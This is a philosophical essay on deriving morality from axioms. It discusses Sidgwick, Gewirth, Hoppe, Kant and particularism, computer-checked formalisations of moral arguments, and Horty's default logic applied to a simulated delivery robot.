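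Sidgwick derived the axiom of *benevolence* from two further claims. The first is that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other, "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The second is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at some part of it. So each of us ought to give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless it is smaller, or we are less able to know it or bring it about.

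None of this says what is good. To reach utilitarianism Sidgwick needed the premise that happiness is the only ultimate good. He argued that nothing has value apart from conscious life, and that when people reflect calmly on why they prize knowledge or beauty, they find that it is for the happiness these bring. If that is right, benevolence requires us to produce as much happiness as we can, whoever enjoys it. (This also assumes that one person's happiness can be added to another's, an assumption that later theorems about welfare make explicit.)

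The premise about happiness does badly on the fourth test. In 1903 G. E. Moore, who had attended Sidgwick's lectures, asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, whereas Sidgwick's view implied that it made no difference which one did.

The axiom of justice has the opposite weakness, in that almost anyone can accept it. A slave-owner could grant that similar people deserve similar treatment and add that race is a relevant difference. *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge* (Lane, 2018) presents a dilemma for theories of this kind, including the version of Sidgwick's theory that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend. Either we cannot know some of the basic propositions by reflection alone, or some are too indefinite to justify the moral claims that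 are supposed to rest on them. The slave-owner illustrates the second possibility. An axiom that listed the relevant differences would rule out his reply, but he would not find it self-evident.

### The conflict between self-interest and the general good

Suppose there is no afterlife, and a woman can save two strangers only by giving up her own life. The axiom of benevolence implies that she ought to save them. But Sidgwick also thought it undeniable that the distinction between one person and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us therefore has a special concern with our own existence. On that view, she could reasonably refuse.

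This conflict comes from egoism, the principle that each person ought ultimately to seek her own greatest happiness. The axiom of prudence is weaker and does not cause the conflict, since it only compares different times in one life and a utilitarian can accept it. The axiom of justice does not exclude egoism, because an egoist can consistently agree that everyone else should be an egoist too. Sidgwick saw one way to argue with an egoist. If she says that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he can ask why someone else's equal happiness is not equally good. This argument does not apply if she says only that she ought to pursue her own happiness.

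Sidgwick was left with an inconsistent set:

- Each person ought to do what is best for herself.
- Each person ought to do what is best for everyone.
- Sometimes no single act is best for both.

These cannot all be true unless someone can have a duty to do two incompatible things. Sidgwick was unwilling to give up either of the first two, so he examined the third. It would be false if a just God rewarded people after death for their sacrifices, but he did not think ethics could prove that. He was also the first president of the Society for Psychical Research, and hoped that its study of mediums and apparitions might provide evidence of an afterlife. He ended the first edition of the *Methods* by calling the search for a perfect ideal of rational conduct "foredoomed to inevitable failure". In later editions he asked whether one might assume that duty and interest coincide, because moral beliefs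 would not be coherent otherwise, and suggested that natural science may depend on assumptions with no better support. That assumption would save the system, but it would rest on coherence rather than the self-evidence he had set out to find. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give up the egoistic principle instead, with the help of an evolutionary argument.

### Thin axioms and rival axioms

Conflict aside, principles as thin as Sidgwick's might still prove a good deal. Franklin (2021), in *'Let no-one ignorant of geometry…'*, thinks that equality can be as productive in ethics as it is in Archimedes' proof about the lever. In that proof, a weight of 2 sits one foot to the left of the pivot, and a weight of 1 sits two feet to the right. If both weights are soft clay, the heavy one can be spread evenly over four feet of beam and the light one over two feet, each around its own centre. The clay then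 forms an even layer from three feet left of the pivot to three feet right of it. The two sides are alike, so the beam balances, and therefore it balanced before the clay was spread.

The example is a good one, but besides symmetry, the proof assumes that spreading a weight around its centre leaves its effect on the beam unchanged. The physicist Ernst Mach objected that anyone who assumes this has already assumed the law of the lever. A moral argument from equality also needs extra premises, and people are more likely to disagree about those than about how weights affect a beam.

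The history of geometry is less encouraging. Euclid's fifth postulate is equivalent to the claim that exactly one parallel to a straight line passes through any point not on the line. Mathematicians tried for about two thousand years to prove this from his other assumptions. In the 1820s János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently assumed that there was more than one parallel, and developed a strange geometry in which they found no contradiction. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami showed that if their geometry contained a contradiction, Euclid's would too.

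If great circles such as the equator count as straight lines, a globe has no parallel lines. A path from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole forms a triangle with three right angles. So the theorem Locke chose as his standard of certainty, that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles, is false on a globe, though it is true on a flat surface.

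Egoism and benevolence resemble rival geometries, because each seems consistent on its own. Mathematicians can keep all their geometries and use whichever fits the surface they are studying, but the woman who could save the strangers must either save them or not. Justin Clarke-Doane, whose book *Morality and Mathematics* Franklin discusses, likewise holds that almost any consistent answer in mathematics or ethics is true of something, but that a person making a decision has to choose one option.

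Franklin replies that the parallel postulate is neither true nor false until someone says which surface it is about. "In Euclid's plane there is exactly one parallel" is true, and no rival geometer denies it. This seems right about geometry, but it is of little use in ethics. An egoist can agree that *according to utilitarianism* the woman ought to die for the strangers, and we still wouldn't know whether she ought to.

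Franklin prefers to compare ethics with arithmetic, or with Euler's proof that nobody could walk over each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Passing through a piece of land uses two bridges, and every piece of land there had an odd number of them. The proof relies on no disputed axiom. For Franklin, the moral counterpart is the equal worth of persons. Yet he concedes that Plato and Aristotle had barely heard of it, and that Singer replaces it with equal consideration of interests, whoever has them. From that principle Singer concludes that an animal's pain counts as much as an equal pain in a human being. He also concludes that killing a newborn baby can be permissible, since a newborn cannot yet want to go on living. Franklin rejects this, but the two men cannot settle their disagreement with a proof like Euler's.

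### Arguments for the opposite

The computer engineer Wei Dai describes another difference in an online essay, *Morality Isn't Logical*. Once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they can stop worrying that someone will prove the opposite. Moral arguments give no such assurance, because people regularly answer them with arguments for the opposite conclusion. Someone who hears the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, might end up with different beliefs. Wei Dai writes that, for all we know, a person thinking about fairness is "just taking a random walk" from one conclusion to the next.

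In ethics, as in mathematics, valid arguments from a consistent set of premises cannot prove both a conclusion and its denial. But someone who wants to resist a moral conclusion seldom keeps the same premises. An argument from benevolence that the woman should make the sacrifice and an argument from egoism that she should refuse can both be valid, and a proof-checker would accept both. Mathematicians mostly avoid this problem because they agree on what they may assume.

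One commenter on the essay gave the example of the Pythagoreans, who had no rigorous definition of number and disagreed about whether irrational numbers existed. Later mathematicians made the ideas precise and settled the question. Moral philosophers may now be at the Pythagorean stage. The commenter added that slow progress is unsurprising, because whole numbers are among the simplest things people can think about and human preferences are among the most complicated. Wei Dai answered that he had claimed only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so might turn out to be impossible. He gave the question of which infinite sets really exist as a similar case in mathematics.

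The commenter is right that disagreement over axioms does not show that none of them is true. Two contradictory axioms cannot both be true, but one of them may be. Locke went further in his early lectures, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* summarises, and treated disagreement as evidence *for* a moral law, since people who argue about what it requires must agree that it exists. But their agreement does not show that it exists, just as agreement among people who argue about what ghosts want does not show that there are ghosts.

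Even if some moral axiom is true, no one may know which one. Sidgwick's fourth test implies that an egoist and a utilitarian who have reflected equally carefully should both suspend judgement, unless one can show that the other is already committed to the disputed premise.

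## Deriving rights from the act of choosing or arguing

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that everyone, including egoists, already accepts a moral premise. Anyone who acts does so for some purpose. Gewirth argued that she must therefore claim certain rights for herself, and must then grant the same rights to everyone else or contradict herself.

### Gewirth's proof

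The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents the proof from the agent's own point of view. With its opening moves written out, it goes like this:

1. I act for a purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so I regard them as necessary goods.
4. So I must have them.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with my having them.
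6. So I have a right to them.
7. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

"Good" in the second step means only "worth pursuing". In this sense, a burglar thinks it good to break into a house. Freedom means controlling what one does through informed and unforced choice. Well-being begins with life, health and food. Gewirth also included keeping what one has, which theft and broken promises threaten, and having the education, income and self-esteem to do more. Each addition to this list weakens the third step, because many people without an income achieve some of their purposes.

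Until the last step of Gewirth's argument, the agent considers only her own interests. She must then accept that other people can claim rights for the same reason she does. If a burglar has a right to freedom and well-being just because he has purposes, so does the householder. Gewirth called this conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires each of us to respect the freedom and well-being of the people our actions affect, as well as our own.

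Gewirth did not think he had broken Hume's Law, because his premises include an evaluation, the agent's own judgement that her purpose is good. As a result, he strictly proved only that every rational agent must *believe* that all agents have rights, which could be true even if nobody had any. Gewirth replied that a rational agent ought to do whatever he is justified in thinking he ought to do, so the difference has no practical importance.

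### From needing something to having a right to it

Most critics attack the step from "I must have these things" to "other people ought not to interfere". Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), agreed that agents need freedom and well-being, but argued that needing something is different from having a right to it. If I have a right to something, others ought not to stop me getting it, whether or not it would do me any good, and this does not follow from my merely needing it. MacIntyre added that people can claim rights only in societies with rules that create them, and compared claiming a right elsewhere to presenting a cheque where money does not exist.

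Williams made a related objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). An agent naturally wants others to leave her free, but she need not lay down a rule for them, and not laying one down does not give them permission to interfere.

Gewirth answered that the agent cannot stay neutral. If she denies that she has a right to the things she has just said she must have, she accepts that other people may leave her without them. In *A Brief Rejoinder*, Gewirth (1985) also rejected MacIntyre's history, arguing that claims to rights rest on what action requires, and that these requirements apply to every agent who wants to achieve something, in any kind of society.

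The reply to MacIntyre's history seems fair, but the reply about neutrality is less convincing. A chess player needs her queen to win and will do all she can to keep it, but she does not think her opponent has a duty to leave it alone. Freedom matters far more than a queen, and people will defend it much harder, but a stronger need does not by itself create a duty for someone else.

White, in *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, thinks that MacIntyre and Williams misread Gewirth, and restates Gewirth's argument for a general reader. White argues that you have to agree that, other things being normal, it is all right for you to breathe and to resist someone who tries to stop you, and that you must then also say that the attacker has no right to stop you. But permission to resist does not show that the other person lacks permission to try. In chess, for example, a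 player is allowed to defend her queen and her opponent is allowed to attack it.

White admits that, before the final step, self-interest would oblige you to try to kill White without warning if you would freeze without White's coat and killing were the best way to get it. The final step is supposed to forbid the killing. But a consistent egoist of the kind Sidgwick described can generalise differently and conclude that everyone ought to take the coat they need.

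White also holds that readers who ask whether each claim follows deductively from the one before are evading the argument, and that they should ask instead whether they must accept the claim. Two researchers in Berlin had already used a computer to check whether the claims follow deductively.

### The proof on a computer

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote the argument out for Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks reasoning. The user types in definitions, axioms and steps in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if it can derive that step from the statements the user cites. Other programs can search for the small steps in between.

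They also used a model finder called Nitpick, which tries to build a small imaginary universe where every statement in a given list is true. If it succeeds, the statements do not contradict one another. It can also look for a universe where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, which would show that the argument is invalid.

In their version, a person has a right to freedom and well-being if it ought to be that nobody interferes with her having them. Gewirth's stated premises did not get the computer that far, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added some:

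- Being an agent is essential to an individual, so whoever counts as an agent from one point of view does so from every other.
- If something possible is necessarily good for an agent, it ought to be the case. ("Necessarily" here means roughly "by definition".)
- If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when it cannot come about.

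The argument continues as follows. Freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so it ought to be that I have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them, and so it ought to be that nobody interferes, which by definition means that I have a right to them. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report that a standard laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. They do not set out to defend Gewirth, and they call the problems they repaired minor.

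The premise about interference is odd because it runs in both directions. It implies that if an avalanche has trapped a lone hiker and she cannot possibly be well, somebody must be interfering with her.

The premise about goodness matters more, because it is the step that MacIntyre rejected. The commentary in the proof file, *GewirthArgument*, describes the duty this premise creates as instrumental, like the duty to go to the fridge if you want orange juice. But the logic has no separate "ought" for instrumental duties, so the "ought" that begins as advice to me ends up as a duty of other people not to interfere.

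In the 2018 theorem, each agent has a right from her own point of view. In a stronger theorem, added in April 2019, every agent grants the right to all the others. According to the commentary, the step from "I" to everybody required no universal moral principle. The step is purely logical, but the premise about goodness already covers what is good for any agent, from anyone's point of view. An egoist might accept that premise only as it applies to her own good.

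Nitpick found a model that satisfies the full set of axioms, so they are consistent. The model has one individual and two possible worlds, and she has freedom and well-being in one world but lacks them in the other. It needs two worlds because, in this logic, something can be obligatory only if it could either happen or fail to happen. The model does not show that the axioms are true. Because it has only one individual, it also does not show that they remain consistent when two people have rights against each other.

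The premise about goodness is also much stronger than it sounds. It makes every possible state of affairs obligatory on the condition that it is necessarily good for the agent. In this logic, such a conditional duty exists only if its condition can be true. Whether something is good "by definition" does not vary from world to world, so anything that can be necessarily good is necessarily good. The premise therefore implies that everything possible is necessarily good for everybody.

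The proof uses the added premise, not the fact that I have a purpose, to establish that something is good for me. It therefore doesn't need Gewirth's first two steps, and the same method would prove that I ought to *lack* freedom and well-being. Nitpick could still find a model because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

So the proof is valid, and anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The computer has made it easier to see which one. A better premise might avoid the problem, and it would be easy to test. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) recommends using such programs to change an axiom, or the logic itself, and see what follows. But a new premise would still have to let the agent infer what others ought to do from what is good for her, and an egoist could still reject it.

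### Hoppe's argument from arguing

Hans-Hermann Hoppe, an economist who wants private property and contracts to replace the state, starts his case for libertarianism from the act of arguing. He thinks that everyone who argues against libertarianism commits a performative contradiction. Philosophers use this term for making a statement that is false whenever that particular person makes it. For example, Bill Clinton could not truthfully say "Bill Clinton is dead," even though the sentence does not contradict itself.

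*Argumentation and Self-Ownership*, published in Mises Daily, starts from the claim that people can justify a rule only by arguing for it. It holds that each side needs exclusive control of their own body to argue, so anyone who joins an argument has already accepted that people have a right to control their own bodies.

Hoppe argues that people must also stay alive to argue, which requires using things other than their own bodies. If nobody could use an unowned thing until every possible claimant had agreed, including people not yet born, everyone would die before the discussion started. He concludes that whoever first puts an unowned thing to use becomes its owner, and that nobody can justify a tax that transfers wealth from these owners to latecomers.

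The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard called Hoppe's argument "a dazzling breakthrough for political philosophy". Ashbach (2021), in *Limited Self-Ownership*, finds a gap in Hoppe's unexplained step from *control* of one's body to the *right* to control it. Gewirth's critics found much the same gap between needing freedom and having a right to it.

In *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic*, Murphy and Callahan (2006) largely share Hoppe's political conclusions but reject his proof. They point out that nobody needs two kidneys to argue, so a person can argue without contradiction that the state should take one of yours for a patient who needs it. Someone can also argue for wartime conscription without contradiction, because he uses no force during the debate and is defending its use at some other time.

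Hoppe had replied to earlier critics that his proof, like a mathematical proof, remains valid when people stop discussing it. Murphy and Callahan agree that proofs remain valid, but they think Hoppe's proof never covered times when people are not arguing. For example, a cinema's rule of silence can be justified even though it stops people from debating the rule during the film.

Hoppe's proof also establishes rights only for the people taking part in the argument. Aristotle could have told other Greeks that barbarians were natural slaves without denying his listeners any rights. A defender might reply that barbarians can argue too, so they must have the same rights. But then the rights depend on an ability that babies and people in comas lack. If the defender extends the rights to all humans anyway, an animal-rights activist can ask why chickens don't have them too.

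The most damaging objection is that letting someone use a thing does not concede that he owns it. Suppose someone believes everybody should own land. Anyone who debates with him has to let him stand somewhere, but that does not make the spot his. In the same way, I can let you use your mouth to argue with me without conceding that you own your body. Hoppe's own allies think a convicted criminal may lose full ownership of himself, and they would hardly say that a judge contradicts herself by hearing his appeal.

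The argument still has defenders. Dominiak (2023), in *Argumentation Ethics, Self-Ownership, and Hohfeldian Analysis of Rights*, maintains that a careful classification of rights supports Hoppe's main premise. But even a successful proof might establish less than Hoppe's admirers hope, because Hoppe denies that he has derived an "ought" from an "is" and says that calling a rule just does not imply that anyone ought to follow it. A tax collector could then accept every step of the proof and go on collecting. Hoppe would call him dishonest if he claimed that the tax was justified, but the collector need not make that claim.

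### A welfare state or no state

Gewirth and Hoppe both start from things people cannot avoid doing, but they reach opposite political conclusions. Gewirth held that we must help people who cannot secure freedom and well-being for themselves if we can do so without a comparable loss to ourselves. This is close to Singer's rescue principle, and Gewirth's proof is one attempt to support it. When rights conflict, the one that matters more for being able to act takes priority. A drowning child's life therefore outweighs the rescuer's clothes, and a poor family's health care outweighs a rich family's claim to keep all its money.

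In *The Community of Rights* (1996), Gewirth went further, arguing that the state must ensure that everyone able and willing to work has a job, and that workers should own and control the firms that employ them. He was less certain about worker ownership because it depends on facts about motivation and productivity, and he wanted voters to decide on it.

Hoppe thinks that no argument could justify the taxes this would require. A government cannot have both a duty to tax the rich for the sake of the poor and a duty not to, so at least one of the two arguments has a false premise or an invalid step. The computer-checked theorem does not help Gewirth much here, because it establishes a right against interference. That right covers ordinary misfortune only under the strange premise that somebody is to blame for the avalanche.

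Gewirth also reached an extreme conclusion about individual conduct. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless Abrams, a young lawyer, publicly tortures his mother to death. Gewirth said that Abrams must refuse, because every innocent person, including his mother, has an absolute right not to be tortured to death. If he refuses and the terrorists destroy the city, they are responsible for the deaths and he is not, because their own free action comes between his refusal and the deaths. But thousands of people still die, and someone who thinks Abrams should prevent this will not care much who is to blame.

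### Kant and the murderer at the door

Immanuel Kant had defended a similar refusal two centuries earlier. His *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) proposed a test for *maxims*, the principles people take themselves to be acting on. We may act on a maxim only if we could also will that everyone act on it. Suppose I need money and plan to borrow it by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who needed money did this, lenders would stop lending and the false promise would no longer work, so I must not make it.

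In a 1797 essay, Kant argued that you must not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether the friend he means to kill is inside. If you tell the truth, Kant thought, the murderer is to blame for what he does with it. But suppose you say your friend is out, not knowing that he has slipped away, and the murderer leaves and kills him in the street. Kant thought people could then justly hold you responsible for the death. Gewirth's reasoning about Abrams would blame the murderer in both cases.

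Kant's test does not obviously forbid lying to a murderer. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard interprets it as ruling out maxims that would defeat their own purpose if everyone followed them. She argues that the test allows the lie when the murderer hides his intentions. He assumes you do not know he is a murderer, so he would believe you even if everyone lied to known murderers. She accepts that this argument does not cover a murderer who openly announces his plan, and says that in that case you should refuse to answer.

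In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) formalized Korsgaard's interpretation in Isabelle as an early step towards machines that can reason about ethics. A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, and it is forbidden if the goal does not come about when everyone adopts the maxim. Singh used Nitpick to confirm that this rule does not follow from the underlying logic alone, and so added it as an axiom.

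Singh first found, unexpectedly, that the rule produces a contradiction if it covers every maxim. To avoid this, Singh had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already include the act and the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". The restriction makes sense, since nobody could use such a maxim to decide what to do, but it had not come up in the literature on Kant despite more than two hundred years of discussion of the test.

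Singh then checked the system against eight properties that a Kantian theory should have. For example, duties should never contradict each other, and the theory should be able to forbid acts like killing, which would remain possible however many people did them. Singh's system had all eight properties, an earlier formalisation by Moshe Kroy had two, and the underlying logic on its own had none. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller extended the same logic, and its tolerance of contradictory duties let their axioms pass. Singh drew the eight properties from the philosophical literature and moral intuition, and adjusted the system until it had them. The result is therefore evidence that the system matches what Kantians already believe, but it gives no independent support to those beliefs.

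The system also proved that lying is wrong and joking is permissible. Singh assumed that if everyone told a particular falsehood, nobody would believe it. A lie would then fail, because it succeeds only if somebody believes it, but a joke could still succeed.

The program also proved that you may lie to the murderer, reaching Korsgaard's verdict without using her argument. To capture her reasoning, Singh had supplied assumptions about when people believe each other and what they would notice if everyone adopted a maxim. According to a comment beside the proof, these assumptions were too weak to produce a prohibition on lying to a liar, and the proof does not use them.

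All these results depend on how someone describes the maxim before giving it to the program. Singh concedes that a man called John Doe could adopt the maxim of lying for quick cash whenever one's name is John Doe. This maxim passes the test because lenders would go on trusting everybody else, and nothing in the formal system implies that a person's name is morally irrelevant. In another of Singh's examples, critics object that Kant's test would forbid a man to marry a man, because no more children would be born if all men did so. Kantians answer that his real maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone could adopt. The test therefore forbids or allows the same marriage depending on how the maxim is described.

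## Whether morality can be written as rules without exceptions

Kant thought that every lie is wrong, so he could deduce that it is wrong to lie to the murderer at the door. If lying were only usually wrong, he could not have deduced that this lie is wrong. Deducing what someone ought to do requires a general premise that holds in every case, and many philosophers have doubted that morality has any such premises.

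Philosophers usually trace this doubt to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), he warned against seeking more exactness than ethics allows, and thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. He took a similar view of law. A legislator writes for the usual case, and in an unusual one a judge should decide as the legislator would have done had he known of it. Aristotle compared such decisions to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone. He did say that murder and theft are always wrong, but he thought their names already imply badness, so anyone who calls a killing murder has judged it wrong before the deduction starts.

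Absolute rules can also conflict with each other. Suppose that lying is always wrong and that we must always protect a friend from a murderer. If only a lie would protect the friend, at least one of these rules must be false. A theory with only one principle, such as utilitarianism, avoids such conflicts, though some people who accept its reasoning limit the cases they apply it to.

### Duties that other duties can outweigh

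In 1930 the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross proposed more modest rules: duties that always count but that other duties can outweigh. He listed duties to keep promises, make up for wrongs we have done, return kindness, promote justice, help others, improve ourselves and avoid harming anyone. He called them *prima facie* duties, a misleading name because it suggests that they may turn out on closer inspection not to count at all. Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism*, gives the example of stealing a stranger's change because there is no other way to phone for an ambulance. The theft is right, but the fact that it is theft still counts against it.

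Ross's rules have no exceptions, so we can use them in deductions, but the conclusions are weak. If breaking a promise always counts against an act, and this act breaks a promise, then something counts against the act, but it does not follow that the act is wrong. To decide that, we have to weigh the promise against everything else, and Ross gave no formula for doing so. A strict ranking of the duties would provide one, but as Hooker points out, the duties would then amount to one long principle: never do A, never do B except to avoid A, never do C except to avoid A or B, and so on. Ross rejected any such ranking. A promise to meet for lunch matters less than a stranger's broken leg, but a promise to bring a diabetic friend her insulin matters more than a stranger's sprained finger.

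Ross was more confident about the duties themselves, and compared our knowledge of them to our knowledge of arithmetic. We find that two matches and two matches make four, then that two balls and two balls on a wire do too, and finally see that it is the nature of two and two to make four. He thought we likewise see that we have a reason to keep one promise, then another, and finally that we have a reason to keep any promise.

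Jonathan Dancy, a radical critic of moral principles, asks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* what we could notice about one promise that would tell us about all the others. One answer is that a feature matters in a case if it would decide the issue when no other feature was relevant. But any feature would decide the issue under that condition, so the test cannot pick out the ones that matter. Dancy compares it to judging a footballer's contribution to a win by asking how the match would have gone with nobody else on the field.

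### What the good person knows

John McDowell approached the question through the knowledge of a good person. In a 1979 article he argued that she knows what to do because she is "one who sees situations in a certain distinctive way", and not because she applies universal principles. If she tried to write her knowledge down as rules, sooner or later a case would come up in which following them mechanically struck her as wrong. (Michael Oakeshott thought much the same about political skill.)

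McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about rules. A pupil who has been adding two writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. He could misapply any further rule we gave him to explain the first one, so at some point he has to see for himself how to continue. But this is as true of arithmetic as of ethics, and people can still deduce things in arithmetic. Seeing the answer at once also doesn't mean that there is no rule. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, point out that a speaker may see at once that a sentence is ungrammatical even if grammar consists of rules.

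### Reasons that change sides

Dancy's argument threatens even Ross's modest rules. He holds that a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another, or not count at all, a doctrine he calls the *holism* of reasons. The view he bases on it is *particularism*. With pleasure as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. A fact that is a reason to believe something in one case may be a reason to disbelieve it in another.
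2. Reasons for action can vary in the same way.
3. Moral reasons are no different. The pleasure people would get from a picnic counts in favour of holding it, but the pleasure a crowd gets from watching a hanging makes the hanging worse.
4. A moral principle, even one of Ross's, requires some feature to count on the same side every time.
5. So moral thinking does not depend on principles.

Dancy supports the claim about belief with the example of a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. For someone who knows she has taken the drug, it is a reason to think the thing is blue, and no reason to think it is red. His example for action is the law. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that interferes in private life.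 Dancy thinks moral reasons should work the same way, since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones.

He allows that a few features might always count in the same way, but he denies that morality depends on them.

One reply is to describe the feature more exactly. Hooker suggests that non-sadistic pleasure always counts in favour of an act and sadistic pleasure always counts against it. Similarly, he suggests that keeping a promise always counts in an act's favour if what you promised was morally permissible and nobody obtained the promise by force or fraud. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. For instance, a spot's seclusion may be a reason to go there on a sunny afternoon and to stay away at midnight, but Hooker thinks the underlying reason both times is your own good. Crisp also gives an example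 of a reason that is hard to imagine ever counting in favour of an act, which is that the act would make an animal suffer.

Dancy answers that the extra conditions are not part of the reason. The fact that nobody threatened you is not a reason to do what you promised, but it enables the promise to be one. On his view, the longer rule guarantees only that some part of it is a reason. That seems right about reasons, but a deduction needs only that guarantee. "If you freely made a permissible promise, you have some reason to keep it" is a usable premise, whichever part of it we call the reason. The deduction would fail if the list of exceptions were endless. Dancy's examples do not show that it is, though Hooker's short list may be incomplete.

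Hooker also questions the comparison between belief and action. Someone who breaks a promise because of an emergency still owes an apology, but a drugged person's impression of colour gives them no reason to believe it. These cases aren't quite parallel, because the emergency outweighs the promise while the drug cancels the impression's value as evidence. A promise made at gunpoint is a closer match to the drug case, because the threat cancels the promise and no apology is owed for breaking it.

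McKeever and Ridge accept that reasons may vary but deny that particularism follows. On their reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the act passes Kant's test, and otherwise counts for nothing. The importance of happiness then varies from case to case, but an exceptionless principle determines how, so variation alone does not establish particularism. Dancy has replied that if reasons work as he says, any principles that did hold would be "cosmic accidents". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good just is being a non-malicious pleasure, it is no accident that all non-malicious pleasures are good.

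*Turning on Default Reasons* also argues that odd examples prove little. It notes that even a utilitarian can admit that the colour of someone's shoelaces matters morally in the right context, because it may affect what happens.

### Trusting a particularist

Hooker also has a practical objection to particularism. In his example, a farmer called Patty wants you to help with her harvest this week and promises to help with yours next month. Without the deal, you will both go bankrupt. Neither the law nor her reputation can make her keep her word, and all you know about her is that she is a sincere particularist who does whatever she thinks right. Next month, she may decide that her promise has no weight. Since she thinks any fact can matter, you cannot tell in advance which facts might lead her to decide this.

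Gerry, another farmer, offers the same deal but accepts duties like Ross's. He would break his promise to save a relative's life, but he would always give it some weight, and you know roughly what could outweigh it. (Hooker adds that Gerry would not break it to spend the week working for Oxfam, even though that would prevent more suffering. A strict follower of Singer might be a riskier partner.)

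You would probably choose Gerry, but that doesn't show that he is right about ethics. As Hooker grants, someone who never broke a promise would be even more reliable, and most people think such a person would sometimes act wrongly. Hooker therefore uses trust only to choose between views that are otherwise equally plausible.

Even then, the argument depends on Patty being a stranger. Hooker says some of his best friends consider themselves particularists and are thoroughly dependable. He suggests that such people may be following principles without realising it. That may be true, but this suggestion protects his view from contrary evidence, much as the appeal to hidden causes protected Spinoza's view of suicide.

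### A promise and a drowning friend

Rules with exceptions are of little use in deduction, but not all formal reasoning is deductive. In *defeasible* reasoning, a new premise can force us to withdraw a conclusion, whereas adding a premise to a deductively valid argument never makes it invalid. Computer scientists have built many systems for defeasible reasoning, including the default logic that Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default rule lets us draw a conclusion unless something defeats it. The philosopher John Horty adapted Reiter's logic to reasons in a 2007 paper and a later book, both titled *Reasons as Defaults*.

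Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, describe a case that shows how it works. You have promised to meet Emma for lunch. On the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal, and you cannot both rescue him and meet her. We need two default rules:

- If you promised to meet Emma, meet her.
- If Max is drowning, rescue him.

We also need a priority, which puts the rescue rule above the promise rule. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out Horty's method for getting from rules to a verdict. We look for a set containing all and only the rules that are binding given that set. A rule is binding if it passes three tests:

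- Its condition is true, given the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the set.
- Its own conclusion does not contradict those facts and conclusions.
- No higher-priority rule with a true condition has a conclusion that, given the facts, rules it out.

Before you reach the canal, only the promise rule has a true condition. It passes the other tests too, so you ought to meet Emma. Once we add the facts that Max is drowning and that you cannot both rescue him and meet Emma, the set containing only the promise rule fails because the rescue rule has priority. The set containing both rules fails because you cannot follow both. The empty set fails because it leaves out the rescue rule, which is binding. The only set that passes is the one containing just the rescue rule, so you ought to rescue Max. You still made the promise, and the rule about promises is unchanged, but we can no longer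 conclude that you ought to meet Emma.

Now suppose you had only inferred that Max was drowning, by another default rule, from the way he was thrashing about. You then learn that he is rehearsing a scene for a film and would be thrashing about whether or not he was in danger. This fact *undercuts* your reason for thinking he is drowning. It removes that reason without giving you a stronger reason to think he isn't. The rescue rule no longer applies, so you ought to meet Emma after all.

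Undercutting also covers part of Dancy's drug example, where looking red stops being a reason to think that something is red. A further rule can lead the drugged person to conclude that it is blue. General rules can therefore produce the kind of variation that Dancy used to argue against relying on them. *Reasons as Defaults* (Thomason, 2012), a review of Horty's book, reports that Horty prefers a more moderate view than Dancy's.

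### Where the priorities come from

Without the priority, two sets of rules pass the tests, one requiring you to meet Emma and the other requiring you to rescue Max. Horty describes two ways to interpret this result. Either you have two duties that you cannot both fulfil, or your only duty is what the two sets have in common, which is to do one or the other. If we reverse the priority, the same method leads to the conclusion that you ought to leave Max in the canal and go to lunch. So the conclusion that you ought to rescue him depends on a moral judgement we made before applying the logic.

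Baum and colleagues make the same kind of judgement for a simulated delivery robot. The robot must rescue anyone who is drowning, and must wait if someone is standing on a narrow bridge, because otherwise it would push them off. Baum and colleagues assume that rescue should come first when the robot cannot do both. They also propose a "moral judge", who could be human, to tell the robot when it has done wrong and why, so that it can revise its rules. If several sets of rules pass the tests, the robot picks one at random.

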